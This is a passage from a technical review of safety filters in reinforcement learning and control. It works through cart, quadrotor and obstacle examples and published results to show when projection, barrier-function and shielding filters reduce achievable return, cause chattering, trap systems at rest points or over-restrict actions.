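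In their test, a small quadrotor tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, twice the safety limit of 0.75 metres. Its conventional controller did not account for the limit. The measure of input change averaged 2.59 without a filter and 30.26 with a standard filter, which minimises only the present correction. A filter that also counted expected later corrections, over ten steps in all, reduced the average to 6.18 while enforcing the same limits, so the limits did not require so much input change. Chattering can also undermine safety, because the filter's guarantee assumes a bound on its model's errors, and engineers may not have tested that bound under such rapid input changes.

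The same three researchers then asked whether training with the filter would help. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, they used PPO to train a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the quadrotor couldn't follow the path exactly without breaking them. Each of the 250 time steps earned a reward of at most 1, so the maximum return was 250.

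The standard agents trained without a filter, and some of them received a penalty for each violation. The other agents trained with three changes at once: the filter corrected their actions, they received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state that the filter could certify as safe. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states. The returns below exclude all penalties.

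| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input change with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
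| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Adding the filter to the plainest agent after training lowered its return by 22 points, from 222.1 to 200.2. Only part of that loss came from adding the filter late, because the agent had earned some of its 222.1 by breaking the limits. The best agent that trained behind the filter is a fairer comparison. It reached 214.1, so about 14 of the 22 points were avoidable.

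But an agent trained without the filter, with only a moderate penalty for violations, also avoided most of that loss, reaching 210.3. The remaining gap of about 4 points is small next to standard deviations of about 14, although some of that spread comes from the different starting states. The experiment doesn't show that filtering caused the whole gain, because the agents trained behind the filter also had a correction penalty and safe starting states. When the researchers tested the three changes separately and in combination, the penalty and the starting states raised returns, while filtering the actions mainly prevented violations. All three together gave the best return.

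They repeated the comparison on a real drone, with agents trained in simulation and five flights for each version. The plain agent scored 263.5 out of a possible 375 behind the filter, the agent with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the best agent trained with the filter scored 316.1. Training with the filter therefore beat the plain agent by 20% but the penalised agent by only 1.4%, and the penalised agent also flew more smoothly. The researchers suggest that the gain over the plain agent was larger than in simulation because the real drone's filter was more cautious, which made the filtered and unfiltered environments differ more.

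The third column of the table shows the opposite mismatch. The agent that scored 214.1 with the filter scored only 31.2 without it, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. A correction penalty of 10 removed this dependence and lowered the score by about 3 points. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports a more dangerous case with three simulated agents and four obstacles. After training with SAC behind a filter, the agents collided in 98.3% of episodes without it. The paper attributes this to action aliasing. The collisions in this setting disappeared when the paper's training method also taught the policy to imitate a filtered controller.

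### An agent that can propose the better action

The defence of filtering is that an agent can learn what the filter will do. Go back to the two motors and suppose that the agent trains behind the ordinary projection filter. If it proposes any action with u₁ above 1, the filter executes (1, u₂), and the cost is

½ + ½(u₂ − 1)²

The agent learns that proposing (2, 0) gives a loss of 1 and proposing (2, 1) gives a loss of ½. It can also propose (1, 1), which the filter does not change. All the best proposals lead to (1, 1), so the projection no longer makes the result worse. This is a single-state example of the theorem of Oh and colleagues.

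Training behind the filter isn't quite enough, because the learner must also record each result under the action it proposed. *Safety Filtering While Training* explains that some algorithms can instead record it under the executed action. Suppose an agent does this for the two motors and fits a quadratic function to its data. It will learn the cost of every safe action correctly and, by extrapolation, place the minimum at (2, 0). It proposes (2, 0), the filter executes (1, 0), and the agent records a cost of 1 for (1, 0), as it predicted. The agent therefore never gets data that would reveal its mistake, even though the filter was on throughout. Such an agent needs Gros and colleagues' remedy of minimising over the safe actions only.

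The loss in the example therefore comes from a mismatch between what the Q-values describe and what the filter does with the chosen action. Training without the filter creates this mismatch, and so, less obviously, does recording the wrong action. Gros and colleagues limited their claim to such cases, saying that projection can't guarantee optimality if the learning method disregards it. Oh and colleagues cite them as an example of the view that safety constraints limit what an agent can achieve, but the two papers are compatible.

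Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can adapt even to a finished filter. On their cart-like problem, the return was −220.64 when the policy and the filter learned together and −230.45 when the policy didn't learn through the filter. They then froze the filter and trained a new policy behind it, and its return was −221.09. On the circling task, the new policy's return was 18.46, nearly as high as the full method's.

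This settles the dispute over projection only for the best achievable performance. If the filter is perfect, and the agent trains behind it and learns the value of its proposals, the two-motor example gives no reason to expect a lower optimum. A given algorithm may still not find the proposals that reach that optimum. In the example, the cost stays the same as u₁ rises above 1, so an algorithm that follows slopes gets no guidance in that direction.

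The objection also applies fully when nobody can retrain the policy. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) study robot policies that learn by imitating large sets of demonstrations in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They report that safety mechanisms added after training change the robot's actions in ways the policy never saw in training, which makes its behaviour unpredictable and its performance worse. They change the filter so that it keeps the robot's motion consistent with what the policy learned. In their tests, this improved task success by up to 68% over filters that only react to danger.

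Gros and colleagues' direct search and Lin and Xu's weighted projection also change the filter, and both can improve a policy without retraining it. However, the filter then needs a reliable Q-function for every task, whereas Oh and colleagues' filter needs only the dynamics and the failure set. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* that making each correction as small as possible does not necessarily minimize the total correction.

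## One-step corrections and consequences many steps later

Engineers often call safety filters myopic, but they use the word for three different faults. Some filters don't check far enough ahead, so they let the system enter a state where it can no longer avoid failure. Others keep each correction small but make so many that the total is large. Still others keep the system safe but leave it permanently stuck short of its goal. Only the first fault is dangerous. The other two reduce performance, and an agent that trains behind the filter can in principle learn to avoid them.

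### Checks that cover only the next step

A filter that tests only the next position can allow an action that makes failure unavoidable, as the example of the cart at x = 4, v = 3 showed. The cart moves before it changes speed, so its next position, x + v, is the same for all three actions. The filter therefore allows all three until x + v exceeds 10, and then rejects all three.

Looking two steps ahead isn't enough either. If the cart holds its speed, it moves to 7 and then 10, which are both on the track, and only leaves the track at the third step. For faster carts, the check has to look even further ahead.

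But a check on the next state can be exact if it tests the right quantity. The condition D ≤ 10 also tests only the next state, and it works because D already includes the braking distance. For any system, checking that the next state is in the maximal safe set accounts for later consequences in the same way.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a one-step filter for physical systems such as data-centre cooling. Each safety signal c, for example a temperature, has to stay below a limit C. A small neural network g estimates how strongly the signal responds to each component of the action:

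c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

The filter projects the proposed action onto the actions that keep the predicted signal within its limit. If at most one signal is at its limit, this takes a single line of arithmetic:

φ(s, a) = a − λg(s), where λ = max{0, (c(s) + g(s)ᵀa − C) / g(s)ᵀg(s)}

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. If the signal were the cart's position, g would be zero because the action has no effect on the next position, and the formula would divide by zero.

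Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be intractable in general, since some actions have long-term effects. They limit their claim to systems where a correction in one step or a few is enough, given some slack in the limits. In two of their four simulated tasks, the agent controls a spaceship's thrust, so the ship has inertia, like the cart. The filter begins to correct when the ship is 0.05 from a wall, in a corridor 1 unit wide. The filter allowed no violations in ten runs on each task, and on the spaceship tasks only the agent with the filter learned to reach the target. The violation count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the data for g, and those episodes could end in a violation.

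A fixed slack works if the system can always stop within it. The cart's braking distance is 1, 3, 6 and 10 at speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the slack has to be large enough for the highest speed. If the top speed is 3 and the filter brakes whenever the next position is beyond 4, no cart leaves the track. However, a cart that arrives at speed 1 stops at position 5, and the filter never lets it move again.

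*Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2020) describes a related problem: a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at each step may let the system get so close to the unsafe region that no available input satisfies the constraints. Cohen and Belta instead add a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the safe set, so that the controller accounts for the danger well in advance.

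Randomness creates a further problem because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% risk of failure at each step becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 steps. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) therefore constrain how the probability of long-term safety changes from one moment to the next. Their check still covers only a short time span, but like D, it tests a quantity that depends on what happens later.

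Training can't repair an invalid filter. With the next-position check as the filter, a cart that always accelerates collects a reward of 10.28 by the step in which it runs off the track, while the best safe run collects 7.14 in total. Even if every episode ended at the first failure, an agent trained to optimality would have no reason to stop in time. A large penalty for failure could change that, but the agent could learn about the penalty only by failing.

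### Small corrections that add up

Many projection filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the chosen safe set and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the filter requires

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), with α between 0 and 1

so that a single step can use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter executes the one closest to the proposal.

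For the cart, we can use h = 10 − D. With α = 1, the condition is D ≤ 10 at the next step. A smaller α makes the filter more cautious. At x = 1, v = 2, the margin h is 6, and with α = 0.5 the next margin must be at least 3. Holding the speed leaves a margin of 4, but accelerating leaves only 1, so the filter blocks acceleration here.

Corrections add up over many steps. Suppose again that α = 1 and the controller always proposes to accelerate. If braking counts as −1, holding as 0 and accelerating as +1, the squared correction is 1 for holding and 4 for braking. The table compares the projection filter with two slower ways to keep the same cart safe.

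| What the cart does | Total squared correction over 12 steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the projection filter | 18 | 7.14 |
| Moves at speed 1 to the end of the track | 14 | 5.86 |
| Never leaves the start | 12 | 0 |

The projection filter makes the smallest possible correction at each step, but its total correction is the largest because a cart that builds up speed needs more braking later. It also has the highest return. A small total correction means only that the executed actions stay close to the proposed ones, which is useful if the proposals are good. Here the proposal is always to accelerate, which is a bad one because the track ends.

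Autenrieb and colleagues consider a more sensible case, in which a fixed controller already steers towards a goal and the filter should disturb it as little as possible overall. Let κ(s) be that controller's action, and let V⋆(s) be the smallest total squared correction from state s onwards that still meets the barrier condition at every step. Then every allowed action satisfies

V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s) + ‖a − κ(s)‖² ≥ 0

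and the best action makes the left side zero. The left side, called the Bellman residual, is the amount by which an action increases the total above its minimum.

Computing V⋆ exactly is usually too hard, so a neural network W approximates it. The filter then chooses the allowed action a and a number δ ≥ 0 that minimise

½‖a − κ(s)‖² + (λ/2)δ²

subject to

W(s′) − W(s) + ‖a − κ(s)‖² ≤ η + δ

Here η is a tolerance, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it by δ. The filter can always relax the residual condition by raising δ, but it can't relax the barrier condition. If W is wrong, the filter may therefore correct too much or too little, but the system stays safe.

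The performance bound comes from adding up the residual condition over N steps. Each W(s′) cancels against the W(s) of the next step, which leaves

J ≤ W(s₀) − W(s_N) + Nη + Σδ

where J is the total correction. An engineer can compute the right side after a run without knowing V⋆. If W is also within ε of V⋆ along the path, and the run is long enough to cover all the corrections that the best policy needs, then

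J ≤ J⋆ + 2ε + Nη + Σδ

where J⋆ is the smallest possible total. The approximation error ε appears only twice, however long the run is. But Autenrieb and colleagues caution that η and the δ terms may themselves depend on how good W is, and that their sum can grow with the length of the run. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement over the ordinary filter.

They tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles to a goal. The averages below are over 100 starting states not used in training.

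| Filter | Mean total squared correction | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Filter that plans 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter cut the mean total by 49.5% and beat the ordinary filter from every starting state. Two more networks, trained from different random initial weights, gave cuts of 50.6% and 49.2%. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the results don't show how well the filter would work in new surroundings.

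One run shows how the learned filter reduced the total cost. At the start, the controller's command met the barrier condition, so the ordinary filter left it unchanged. The learned filter changed it anyway, at a cost of 0.72. Over the whole run, the learned filter's cost totalled 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter, and the smallest distance to an obstacle was 22 centimetres instead of 6.

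An agent that trains behind the ordinary filter could make the same early change of course by itself, because the altered command also meets the barrier condition and the filter would let it through. The large total is a problem for a fixed controller that keeps proposing the same thing, but it doesn't lower the best return that a learning agent can reach.

The remedy may even be counterproductive during training. Unlike a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged, this one sometimes overrides a safe action to avoid later corrections. If the agent's best policy needs that action, the filter could lower the best performance the agent can achieve with it. The cost is also learned for one fixed controller, so it would become outdated as the agent's policy changed.

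### Optimal for which cost?

The ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest correction at each state to the commands of a nominal controller, but it isn't optimal over an infinite horizon. In *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, Krstic (2021) proves that multiplying the correction by any factor of 2 or more makes the filter optimal for a cost function that rewards distance from danger and penalises departures from the nominal controller.

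This is called inverse optimality, because the proof starts with the controller and then constructs a cost that it minimises. Krstic illustrates it with a system that has a single state x and moves at velocity u, where x must not rise above 0. If the nominal controller proposes u₀, the two filters execute

ordinary: u = min{u₀, −x}

doubled: u = min{u₀, −u₀ − 2x}

Suppose the controller always proposes u₀ = 1, which pushes the system towards the limit. The state x approaches 0 with the ordinary filter but settles at −0.5 with the doubled filter, where −1 − 2x = 0. The doubled filter, which is optimal over an infinite horizon, therefore keeps the system further from the limit. Krstic describes such filters as conservative compared with the ordinary one.

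The result says little about return on a task. In the cost for this example, the penalty for departing from the proposal is

(u − u₀)² / (4 · max{0, u₀ + x})

Its weight depends on the state and the proposal in exactly the way needed to make the doubled filter optimal. A designer who rewards distance covered or energy saved has no reason to expect this filter to maximise that reward.

For an agent that learns behind the filter, doubling the correction doesn't change the best achievable return in this example. It only makes the consequences of an excessive proposal worse. Both filters leave u₀ unchanged whenever u₀ ≤ −x, and neither executes anything larger than −x, so an agent that wants to approach the limit as fast as the ordinary filter permits can propose u₀ = −x behind either one.

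### Filters that stop the system short of its goal

A filter can also bring a system to a halt. Suppose a vehicle moves in a plane, with position p = (p₁, p₂), and its controller sets the velocity directly. The goal is the origin, and the nominal controller, u = −p, steers the vehicle straight towards it. A disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1, centred at c = (2, 0), is in the way.

Take h(p) = ‖p − c‖² − 1. In continuous time, the barrier condition is

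∇h(p) · u + αh(p) ≥ 0, with α > 0

At the edge of the disc, h = 0 and the condition reduces to (p − c) · u ≥ 0, so the velocity must not point into the disc.

A vehicle that starts at (5, 0) heads left along the axis. The filter slows it down near the disc as it approaches (3, 0). At (3, 0), the controller proposes a velocity of (−3, 0), straight into the disc, and the closest allowed velocity is zero. The vehicle stays safe but never gets past the disc to its goal.

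Only a vehicle exactly on the axis is stuck. To see this, describe a point on the edge by its angle θ, so that p = (2 + cos θ, sin θ). The part of −p that points along the edge is 2 sin θ, and the filter leaves it unchanged. So while the controller pushes against the disc, the vehicle slides along the edge at the rate

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ

The vehicle doesn't move at θ = 0, but any small positive angle grows. The point (3, 0) is therefore a saddle, which attracts the vehicle along the axis and repels it along the edge. The vehicle takes about 4 units of time to get from θ = 0.001 to θ = 120°, where the direct line to the origin is tangent to the disc and the filter no longer has to intervene.

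Changing the controller's gains can turn the saddle into a trap. Suppose the controller corrects sideways errors k times as strongly, so that u = (−p₁, −kp₂). Near (3, 0), the angle then changes at the rate (3 − k)θ. When k > 3, the pull back towards the axis is stronger than the tendency to slide round the disc, so the vehicle returns to (3, 0) after a small push, and a whole region of starting points leads there.

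The shape of the obstacle matters in the same way. The vehicle could slide away from the disc because the disc is curved. If a square replaces the disc, with its flat front along p₁ = 3 and centred on the axis, even the original controller pulls the vehicle back to the middle of the front.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrated such traps for a closely related controller. It treats the barrier condition as binding and adds a softer requirement that a function V, which measures how far the system is from its goal, should decrease. Their example uses

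V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²)

and a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). Even a trajectory that starts at (4, 4), well away from the disc, ends at the top of it instead of at the origin.

Reis and colleagues give a test based on curvature. A point on the edge where the gradients line up, so that ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0, is attracting if H_V − cH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h. At the top of their disc, c = 3, and H_V − cH_h has the entry 6 − 3 = 3 along the edge and 1 − 3 = −2 across it. The test as stated therefore fails in their own example, although the point does attract. Only the entry along the edge matters, because the barrier condition already controls motion across the edge. For the unit disc and the controller with gain k, that entry is k − 3, which agrees with the calculation above.

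Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show that attracting rest points can occur for a large class of controllers and filter settings, even when the safe set is convex. They also find that filters can cause endless loops and trajectories that run off to infinity. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives the locations of all possible rest points for the kind of controller that Reis and colleagues studied.

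Several remedies change the controller or the filter. Reis and colleagues rotate V as the system nears the obstacle, so that the gradients of V and h never line up. They prove that this leaves no rest points on the edge, and in their simulations every trajectory reached the origin. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (Shangguan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a push at right angles to the safety direction, whose strength depends on how the nominal and safeguarding controls line up. At (3, 0) such a push would move the vehicle sideways, and it could then start to slide round the disc.

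A learning agent needs no special remedy if its reward makes reaching the goal worthwhile. At (3, 0) it can propose the velocity (0, 1), which runs along the edge and passes the filter unchanged, so standing still there forever is not the best policy in the filtered process.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, come close to testing this. They simulate a vehicle behind its filter from many starting points and measure how far it stays from the goal. To reduce that distance, they adjust the controller's gains and two settings of the filter, α and the weights that define the closest action. At every stage of training, their algorithm also ensures that the controller would reach the goal if there were no filter.

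With a single circular obstacle, the initial controller had an attracting rest point on the edge. After training, all the simulated trajectories reached the goal. In a harder test with five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the initial controller had three attracting rest points and one unstable one. The trained controller still had rest points, but all of them were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal.

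These are simple planar systems with linear controllers, and Chen and colleagues adjusted the filter together with the controller, so the improvement isn't due to the policy alone. They also point out that with one obstacle and a linear controller, at least one undesired rest point must remain, and the best training can achieve is a single unstable one. In practice, a small disturbance is enough to move a vehicle off such a point.

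### Planning the recovery

Fallback filters have a similar problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a filter much like the rollout-based one of Oh and colleagues. It accepts an action only if a simulated backup policy could still reach safety afterwards, and otherwise executes the backup action. The combined policy has to be safe but may be suboptimal, because a backup policy that can only stop the vehicle will do so even where the vehicle could have steered round the obstacle.

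Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss with a quantity they call recovery regret. In each state where the filter steps in, it is the difference

V*(s) − Q*(s, backup action)

between the value of acting optimally and the value of taking the backup action once and acting optimally from then on. They average this over the states that the system visits, and count zero where the filter doesn't intervene. For the cart at x = 4, v = 2, the best safe action is worth 5.34 and braking is worth 5.25, so a braking fallback has a regret of 0.09 there.

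Their filter replaces the backup action with a planned one. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, a planner searches for the sequence of n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

while staying in states from which the backup policy could still reach safety. The filter executes the first action of the plan and repeats the process at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the filter uses the ordinary backup action. The learned Q-function supplies an estimate of what happens after the last planned step, so the plan can take account of rewards that are far away.

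Banerjee and colleagues prove that, as the planner searches more and more thoroughly, the recovery regret is at most of order γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon. This bound falls exponentially with n, but can do so slowly. With γ = 0.99, five steps of planning reduce γⁿ only to 0.95. For short plans, the regret depends heavily on how good the Q-function is.

During training, the agent receives a large penalty for each proposed action that triggers the filter, and it also learns from the result of the planned action. Banerjee and colleagues compared this method with the ordinary backup filter on 13 simulated tasks, with five runs each. On the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planning filter intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode, compared with 124.1 for the ordinary filter.

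The two methods' returns differed most on a task where the agent has to pass through the openings in two thick rotating walls. When the agent controlled its acceleration directly, the average return was 13.0 with planning and −0.9 without. When it drove on two wheels, the average was 13.0 with planning and 8.5 without. The two methods did about equally well on an easier task with a single wall. On a mountain-car task, the ordinary filter did slightly better, with a return of 85.1 compared with 81.2 with planning.

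Both filters accept exactly those proposals that lead to a state from which the backup policy can recover. Every planned action also leads to such a state, so an agent behind the ordinary filter could have proposed the planned actions itself and earned the same return. The gap between 13.0 and −0.9 must therefore come from learning, not from a lower optimum behind the ordinary filter.

The trajectories fit this explanation. When an agent behind the ordinary filter approached the first opening, the backup policy pushed it back out, so it had little chance to learn what lay beyond. By the end of training, most of these agents still couldn't get past the first wall. In many cases the filter intervened more often as training went on, because the agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal, and the walls were in the way.

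Planned recovery requires an exact model of a system without randomness, and each intervention took 0.4 seconds of computing time in unoptimised code. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) adds that all filters of this kind need a description of the safe states to plan with. But the agent may need less planning as it improves. On the two-wall task, agents trained with shorter planning horizons eventually performed as well as those with longer ones, although planning just one step ahead did not work.

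## How much safe behaviour the filter allows

The return lost to a filter depends on which actions the filter can output. Let A_φ(s) be the set of actions it can output in state s across all possible proposals. An agent behind the filter can get any action in this set executed by making the right proposal, but no other action. So the filtered optimum is the highest return of any policy that chooses only from A_φ(s) in each state s.

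If every output of the filter is safe, every policy that uses only those outputs obeys the constraint, so the filtered optimum can't exceed the constrained optimum. The two are equal exactly when, for every ε > 0, one of these policies earns within ε of the constrained optimum. The ε matters when there are infinitely many actions. If the best safe speed is 10 and the filter passes every speed below 10 but not 10 itself, the agent may get arbitrarily close to the optimum without reaching it.

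There is also a test for each state. Let Q*_safe(s, a) be the return from taking the safe action a and then acting as well as the constraint allows. The filter's one-step loss in state s is

ℓ(s) = V*_safe(s) − max over a in A_φ(s) of Q*_safe(s, a)

If ℓ is zero everywhere, V*_safe also solves the Bellman equation of the filtered MDP. That equation has only one solution, so the filtered MDP's optimal value equals V*_safe from every starting state. If ℓ is never more than L, the filtered optimum is at most L/(1 − γ) below V*_safe, because the agent loses at most L per step and later losses are discounted.

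A perfect filter passes this test for every task, because it can output every safe action. An imperfect filter can also leave the optimum unchanged. It may block safe actions that no good policy needs, as with the cart that only had to park at x = 5, or even alter safe proposals. Suppose the cart's filter swaps "brake" and "hold" whenever both are safe. The agent can still get either action by proposing the other, so the filtered optimum stays at 7.14.

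### A gap and a detour

A robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. It can drive through a narrow gap, which is safe and takes 3 steps, or take a detour of 7 steps. The reward arrives on the last step, so the discounted reward is 0.9² = 0.81 through the gap and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 by the detour.

A filter that blocks the gap causes a loss of 0.279, about a third of the constrained optimum. Training cannot recover this loss, because no proposal gets the robot through the gap. The best an agent can do is learn to take the detour without delay. The general bound L/(1 − γ) is 2.79 here, ten times the actual loss, because it assumes that the robot meets such a fork at every step.

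The same filter does not reduce the return if the goal is on the robot's side of the gap. If there is no detour, the filter removes the whole return of 0.81. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of four steps matters little, so the filter reduces the return by only 0.039.

The loss in return can also jump as the filter requires more clearance. Suppose the robot is 60 cm wide and the gap is 100 cm, which leaves 20 cm on each side. Requiring 15 cm of clearance doesn't reduce the return, but requiring 25 cm reduces it by 0.279. Raising the requirement from 25 to 40 cm doesn't reduce it further, as long as the detour stays open. So the share of safe actions that a filter blocks is a poor guide to how much it reduces the return.

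### Where conservatism comes from

Most filters work with a smaller set than the maximal safe set. The backup-policy filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* excludes states from which only a better backup policy could keep the system safe. It also requires the backup policy to reach a known safe resting state within a fixed number of steps, so it rejects states from which the policy would succeed too late.

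For the cart, let the backup policy be constant braking and the resting state be a standstill on the track. A cart at speed v needs v steps to stop. Under the definition, the present state is the first of the N states checked, so a horizon of N allows speeds up to N − 1.

| Horizon N | Highest speed allowed | Best return behind the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.86 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.00 |
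| 4 | 3 | 7.14 |

A horizon of 4 is enough here, because the best safe run never goes faster than 3. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a similar filter for systems with learned dynamics, and the filter's safety proof holds for any horizon. An engineer can therefore lengthen the horizon without weakening the guarantee, though a longer horizon takes more computation.

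A short horizon makes a filter stricter only if the filter requires the predicted trajectory to end in a safe resting state. If the filter only checks that the predicted states are free of collisions, a shorter horizon means fewer checks, so the filter allows more actions, including ones that make a later collision unavoidable.

Worst-case assumptions also make a filter more conservative. Suppose the cart's brakes always work, but the filter assumes that one braking attempt could fail. The cart could then travel a further v before it starts to slow down, so the filter requires x + v + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10. The best run this filter permits has speeds 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, stops one unit short of the end and earns 6.41 instead of 7.14. If the brakes really could fail once, the safety constraint itself would require this caution.

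When the dynamics are unknown, the worst case depends on how much data there is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) puts a confidence interval around each transition probability and builds a shield that assumes the most dangerous values inside the intervals. If an action has never led to failure in 10 trials, a 95% interval of this kind allows a failure probability of up to 31%. After 20,000 trials without a failure, it allows up to 0.018%. The shield needs all its intervals to hold at once, so in practice they are wider than these examples suggest.

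Shields built from intervals around estimated probabilities were tested on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples on one Pacman version, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. As the data grew, returns rose to nearly those of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned good returns from little data, but it frequently broke the safety requirement. Using intervals lowered returns at small sample sizes, but that caution was needed for safety.

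These shields tolerate a small probability of failure. Samples alone aren't enough to enforce an absolute ban, because they can't show that a transition is impossible. The upper end of the interval stays above zero, however many trials succeed. The engineer also has to know which transitions can occur, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability and so would have appeared by now.

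Learned safety critics, which are neural networks that predict how safe a state or action is, sometimes overestimate safety and sometimes underestimate it, so engineers usually add a margin. Oh and colleagues set their value-based filter to intervene whenever the predicted safety value fell below 0.4 on the Goal task and 0.1 on the Circle task. With a perfect critic, a threshold of 0 would be enough. The values derive from distances in metres, so these thresholds add roughly 40 cm and 10 cm of clearance.

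*ProSh* (2025) takes the opposite approach for constraints that limit the expected cost of violations. If the critic's error is at most Δ, the method increases the initial budget by 2Δ so that the shielded policies can match the constrained optimum. The expected cost may then exceed its limit by as much as 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c), where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.001 permits an excess of 0.102. An engineer with an imperfect critic can therefore give up some return or some safety, and even a small error may cause a large loss of either.

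### Learned filters that try to block less

Zhang and colleagues train a critic to estimate the harm that remains unavoidable after an action. Let h(s) be positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. The critic approximates

Q_h(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) }

Q_h is the worst harm along the path if the system takes action a and then does everything it can to stay safe. An action is acceptable if Q_h is below zero by at least a margin. An accurate critic would recover the maximal safe set, because Q_h is based on the safest later actions available rather than those of a fixed backup policy or a simplified model.

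A second network then corrects the proposals. Its training minimises the squared size of the correction plus λ times the size of any violation of the critic's condition. A larger λ makes the filter stricter. On the cart-like problem, almost no runs were safe with λ at a quarter of the chosen value, but 99.99% were safe at half. Doubling the chosen value lowered the return only slightly, from −220.64 to −221.42.

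Their humanoid had to walk at a commanded velocity while staying out of protected regions. They compared the learned filter with a barrier filter, run at four settings of its gain α, that treats the robot's body as a moving point with a safety radius.

| Filter | Safe trajectories | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
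| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At equal safety, the return with the learned filter was 183 higher than with the better barrier filter. Part of this difference may come from training rather than from what the filters allow, because the learned filter was used with a policy that had trained with it, while the barrier filters corrected a policy that had trained without them. The barrier filter with α = 1 gave practically the same return as the learned filter, but with about 12 unsafe trajectories out of 4,096 instead of 2.

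In a harder test, a push knocked the robot at the start of each episode. The learned filter kept 85.45% of trajectories safe with a mean return of 80.0, and the strictest barrier filter kept 84.52% safe with a mean return of 115.5. The robot behind the learned filter had learned to fall away from the protected region, which is safe for bystanders but ends the walking task. Zhang and colleagues intended this result, since they put safety strictly first, but it means the learned filter doesn't allow a higher return on every task.

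Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, penalise restrictiveness directly. Their filter allows the actions on one side of a flat boundary, w · a ≥ b, and a neural network chooses the boundary in each state by outputting a vector u of length between 0 and 1:

w = u/‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute components of w. With a single action between −1 and 1, the length of u is exactly the fraction of the range that the filter blocks. At u = 0.9, for instance, b is 0.8 and only the top tenth remains. The network earns reward for every step without failure, minus a penalty proportional to ‖u‖.

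The filter trains inside a learned model of the system. It counts leaving the region where the model is reliable as a failure, so it begins cautiously and loosens as the agent collects data. The tests had ten runs on each of two tasks, a cart that balances a pole while travelling to a goal near the end of its track and a simulated two-legged walker. Failures in training were at least a hundred times rarer than with the other methods, and no run on the cart task had more than one failure. The return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to the best of them on the walker.

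When Eisele and colleagues removed the penalty on the cart task, the filter still prevented failures but the return fell. The safety requirement was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that needless blocking lowered the return.

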